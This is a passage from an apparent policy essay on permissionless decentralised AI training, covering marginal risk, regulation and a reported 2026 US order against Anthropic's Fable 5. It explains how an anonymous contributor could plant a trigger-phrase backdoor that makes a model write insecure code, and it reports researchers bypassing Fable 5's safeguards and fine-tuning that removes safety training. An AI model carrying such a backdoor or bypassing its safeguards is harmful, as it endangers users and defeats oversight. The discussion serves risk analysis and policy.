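Despite the no-off problem, Long concludes that training on networks would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. One reason is that fear of falling behind makes companies careless. Long expects networks to ease this pressure because their pooled computing power could exceed any company's, so developers would do better by cooperating. As evidence that rewards can attract that much equipment, Long estimates that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times what the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy would draw.

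A training network 70 times larger than Meta's purchase would need about 25 million H100s. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of only 15.7 million worldwide at the end of 2025, and it doubts that networks will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Until networks reach that scale, they add competitors to the race rather than end it.

Long also expects public training recipes to remove the risk of poisoned models, in which someone has hidden harmful behaviour. Publishing the data and code helps outsiders find problems, but it doesn't show what an anonymous contributor's update did to the model. A contributor might train the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain rare phrase. The phrase would almost never appear in the text a validator uses to measure the loss, so the update could still score well.

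The blog post *Permissionless Scaling*, drafted with the help of AI models, argues more broadly that Covenant-72B's contributors had a reason to satisfy the validator, which isn't quite the same as improving the model. It adds that anonymous contributors risk neither their reputation nor a lawsuit if they sabotage the model, so its users must check it. Supporters can reply that cheats lose their token payments, and that Covenant-72B's benchmark scores suggest the checks worked. This reply addresses freeloading better than sabotage, because a saboteur may not care about the payment.

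Long's other main argument is that nobody could strip out a model's safeguards if nobody could extract its weights, because any change would then need the network's agreement. This would be a real advantage over open-weight models if the method worked at full scale. The argument doesn't apply to Covenant-72B, whose weights anyone can download. Making weights impossible to extract also makes the no-off problem worse. Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm, observes that the design leaves nobody who can "realign, alter, or revoke" the model.

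Long doesn't estimate how large these benefits are compared with the no-off problem, so the argument doesn't show that the overall risk would fall. The benefit and the danger may also arrive together, because networks could end the race only by outgrowing the largest companies, and at that size their models would be most capable of causing harm and hardest to switch off.

### What the 2026 runs add to existing risks

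*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk of deliberate misuse they add beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. For each threat, the test compares the harm people could do with and without the model, allowing for existing defences and how easily they could improve. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly made this comparison.

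A criminal who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers would have little reason to choose Covenant-72B, so its marginal risk is probably close to zero. It is about as capable as LLaMA-2-70B, which has been available since 2023, and much better models are also free to download. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models, could find the same software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's newest model had found in a disputed security test. Pluralis-8B adds even less risk, because it is smaller and Pluralis kept the checkpoints.

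The invented network's large run is a harder case. Its model would match one that a data centre could train with about 7×10^24 FLOP, more than two and a half times the compute planned for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model. Whether the model added risk would depend on which open-weight models were available when it was released.

Even if the marginal risk is low today, it may rise. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised training would matter more if the companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so. People would keep the models they had already downloaded, but a growing network could eventually produce better ones. Networks can also improve the best open-weight model available, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. But anyone who can rent a few servers can do the same, so a regulator should count only the risk that the network adds beyond that.

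In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use marginal risk to decide how much care a release needs. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and would have to follow such rules. They recommend intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones, but only simplified evaluation and self-governance for models well below the frontier. The 2026 runs clearly qualify for the lighter requirements.

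Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If each release raised the risk by 5% over the one before, fourteen releases would roughly double it, although each might look acceptable on its own. Regulators should therefore compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous release. They should also test what a skilled team could get out of a model by fine-tuning it, because safeguards are easy to remove. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

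The marginal-risk test doesn't settle the no-off problem. Kapoor and colleagues designed the test for deliberate misuse, and Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That finding may not apply to a network that both stores and runs a model, because such a network differs from a file that people download.

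### Whether networks spread power

If these networks reduce the power of a few AI companies, restricting them would sacrifice some of that benefit. Kapoor and colleagues note that only the developer of a closed model decides what it may do, while people can adapt an open model to their own needs. Long writes that if most schools used AI tutors built on the same few models, for example, the companies behind those models would have great influence over how pupils saw the world. Long also hopes that smaller countries could contribute computing power to a shared model and gain a say in its design.

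However, networks don't automatically spread power. Long's proposal gives contributors ownership in proportion to the computing power they supply. If a company brought 350,000 H100s to the invented network, whose chips equal about 5,500 H100s, it would earn more than 98% of the ownership granted from then on. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* also lists talent and routes to market among the causes of concentration, and pooling GPUs does little about either.

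Open projects such as Marin can offer many of the same benefits without anonymous contributors. But Marin's large training run depends on a gift of computing power from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Few projects can count on such a gift. A network that attracts GPU owners doesn't need a wealthy patron, and this is probably the best argument that it offers something other open projects don't.

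*Permissionless Scaling* argues that people without much money would be better served by subsidised access to the leading companies' models. They would get a more capable model than Covenant-72B, but a company or a government can withdraw that access, as happened in June 2026.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave a small group of security partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, a letter notifying a particular company that it needs an export licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

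Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) cites Reuters, which saw the letter, as reporting that officials feared the models could reach Chinese or Russian intelligence services and help people carry out cyberattacks.

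The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could do the same. Galaxy reports that the government took the bypass more seriously. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that some supporters and some opponents of AI regulation criticised the order.

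The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day gap. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. The company promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

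Crypto supporters called the shutdown censorship. The Defiant reported that by 18 June Bittensor's token had risen 11% and Akash's 18%. In July Brukhman (2026), who invests in companies that build decentralised networks, described the networks as a third competitor to the United States and China in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*.

The supporters are right that relying on one company's model is risky. A government cut off a service with hundreds of millions of users within hours, under an order it had not published. But running an open-weight model on a customer's own servers also removes that risk. Galaxy, which has an interest in the success of crypto projects, concedes that this is the first remedy to try and needs "no crypto at all".

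The order also shows why governments want to be able to stop a model. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, they could have limited the harm that evening because one company ran it. A letter to the invented network's foundation could end a training run, but it couldn't stop 300 owners from using their copies. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. Such a process would address much of the supporters' complaint while still letting governments stop a dangerous model.

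### Rules that bind only the people regulators can find

A law that required safety tests for every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would burden only the projects that are easiest to supervise. Marin's organisers are easy to find, so they would have to pay for the tests. An anonymous network could train a model of the same size and ignore the law.

This unfairness is an argument for trying to reach the networks, but strict rules could make it worse. Pluralis could refuse contributors through its Authorizer, and Covenant AI's network needed a validator. If every such component exposed its operator to liability, designers would have another reason to remove it. Some already plan to, so regulation would not be the only cause. These central components also make training simpler and safer, so developers won't remove them without a reason.

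Large AI companies are unlikely to move to permissionless networks to escape regulation. As Transformer notes, training across distant sites is less efficient, and companies keep building giant data centres even though power for them is hard to get. Strict rules are more likely to push small projects out of regulators' sight, and those projects currently add the least risk.

Regulators could instead give networks a reason to stay visible. They might grant a network's token holders limited liability if the network named a legal representative, kept a way to stop training and removed hazardous material from its training data. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable safeguards for open-weight models. Studies they cite found that models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models whose safeguards were added after training, and did no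 worse on unrelated tasks. Users could still give a filtered model dangerous information, for example through a search tool. The invented network's proposal fixes the training data in advance, so its foundation could have the data filtered before the run began.

### Alternatives to controlling training

Regulators can also act after training, when people download a model, pay to use it or try to cause harm with it.

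| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Duties on sites that host weights** | Easy public downloads, including versions with the safeguards removed | Copies that people already have or share directly |
| **Duties on companies that run models for customers** | Misuse on commercial services, whoever trained the model | People who run a model on their own machines |
| **Duties on businesses that build models into products** | Unsafe use in places such as hospitals and banks | Criminals and private users |
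| **Rules for payment services and websites** | Participants who exchange tokens for ordinary money, and users who rely on a public website | Volunteers, direct token trades and models already downloaded |
| **Preparing society** | Harm from any model, including a stolen or foreign one | Threats for which no good defence exists |

Besides deleting files, hosting sites could require developers to release risky models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then gave wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This would be difficult for a network like Covenant-72B's, where every participant has a full copy before testing begins. It would suit Agora better, because Pluralis alone held all the parts of the model.

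Duties on companies that run models cover abilities that training thresholds miss. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) explains that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it uses enough extra computing power on each answer. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. They work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not too skilled. None was adequate against a hostile government that ran the model itself.

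A company that runs models could check customers' identities and watch for signs of an attack, but it may handle millions of small requests, many of them sent by other software. Monitoring these requests is also more intrusive than recording who rented a cluster, because people put medical questions and private documents into their prompts. A sensible rule would reserve close monitoring for the most dangerous abilities. On a GPU marketplace, the person running the model may be a customer who rented the machine for an hour, so that customer or the marketplace company, if there is one, would have to do the checks and monitoring.

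Businesses that put a model into a product are easier to find than participants in a decentralised network, and usually have more to lose. A hospital can test a model before using it with patients, whoever trained it. A duty to test protects patients from a bad model, but does nothing to stop a criminal from using the same model to attack the hospital.

Payment rules could work because GPU owners have bills to pay. A server that draws 10 kilowatts throughout a six-month run uses about 44,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $6,600 at 15 cents each. Most owners would have to sell some tokens to cover this, and an exchange that checks customers' identities could tell the authorities who they are. Blocking those sales would also hurt lawful contributors, so it is best kept for networks that have ignored an order to stop.

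Preparing society is the only one of these measures that helps against a criminal who is already running a copy of a model at home. Tse and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order. If these companies check every sequence, they can catch a customer trying to build a dangerous virus, whichever AI model the customer used. Better security at a hospital likewise protects it from human hackers and from attacks that use Covenant-72B or Kimi K2.7. Kryś and colleagues think that governments may not need to intervene in decentralised training if the networks stay well behind the frontier and such defences develop in time.

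The defences have to spread faster than the abilities they guard against, and a small hospital may take years to replace vulnerable equipment. Most of the cost also falls on hospitals, DNA companies and taxpayers rather than on the people who train the models. But much of this spending would be worthwhile even if permissionless networks never trained a dangerous model, because companies and governments might still train one.
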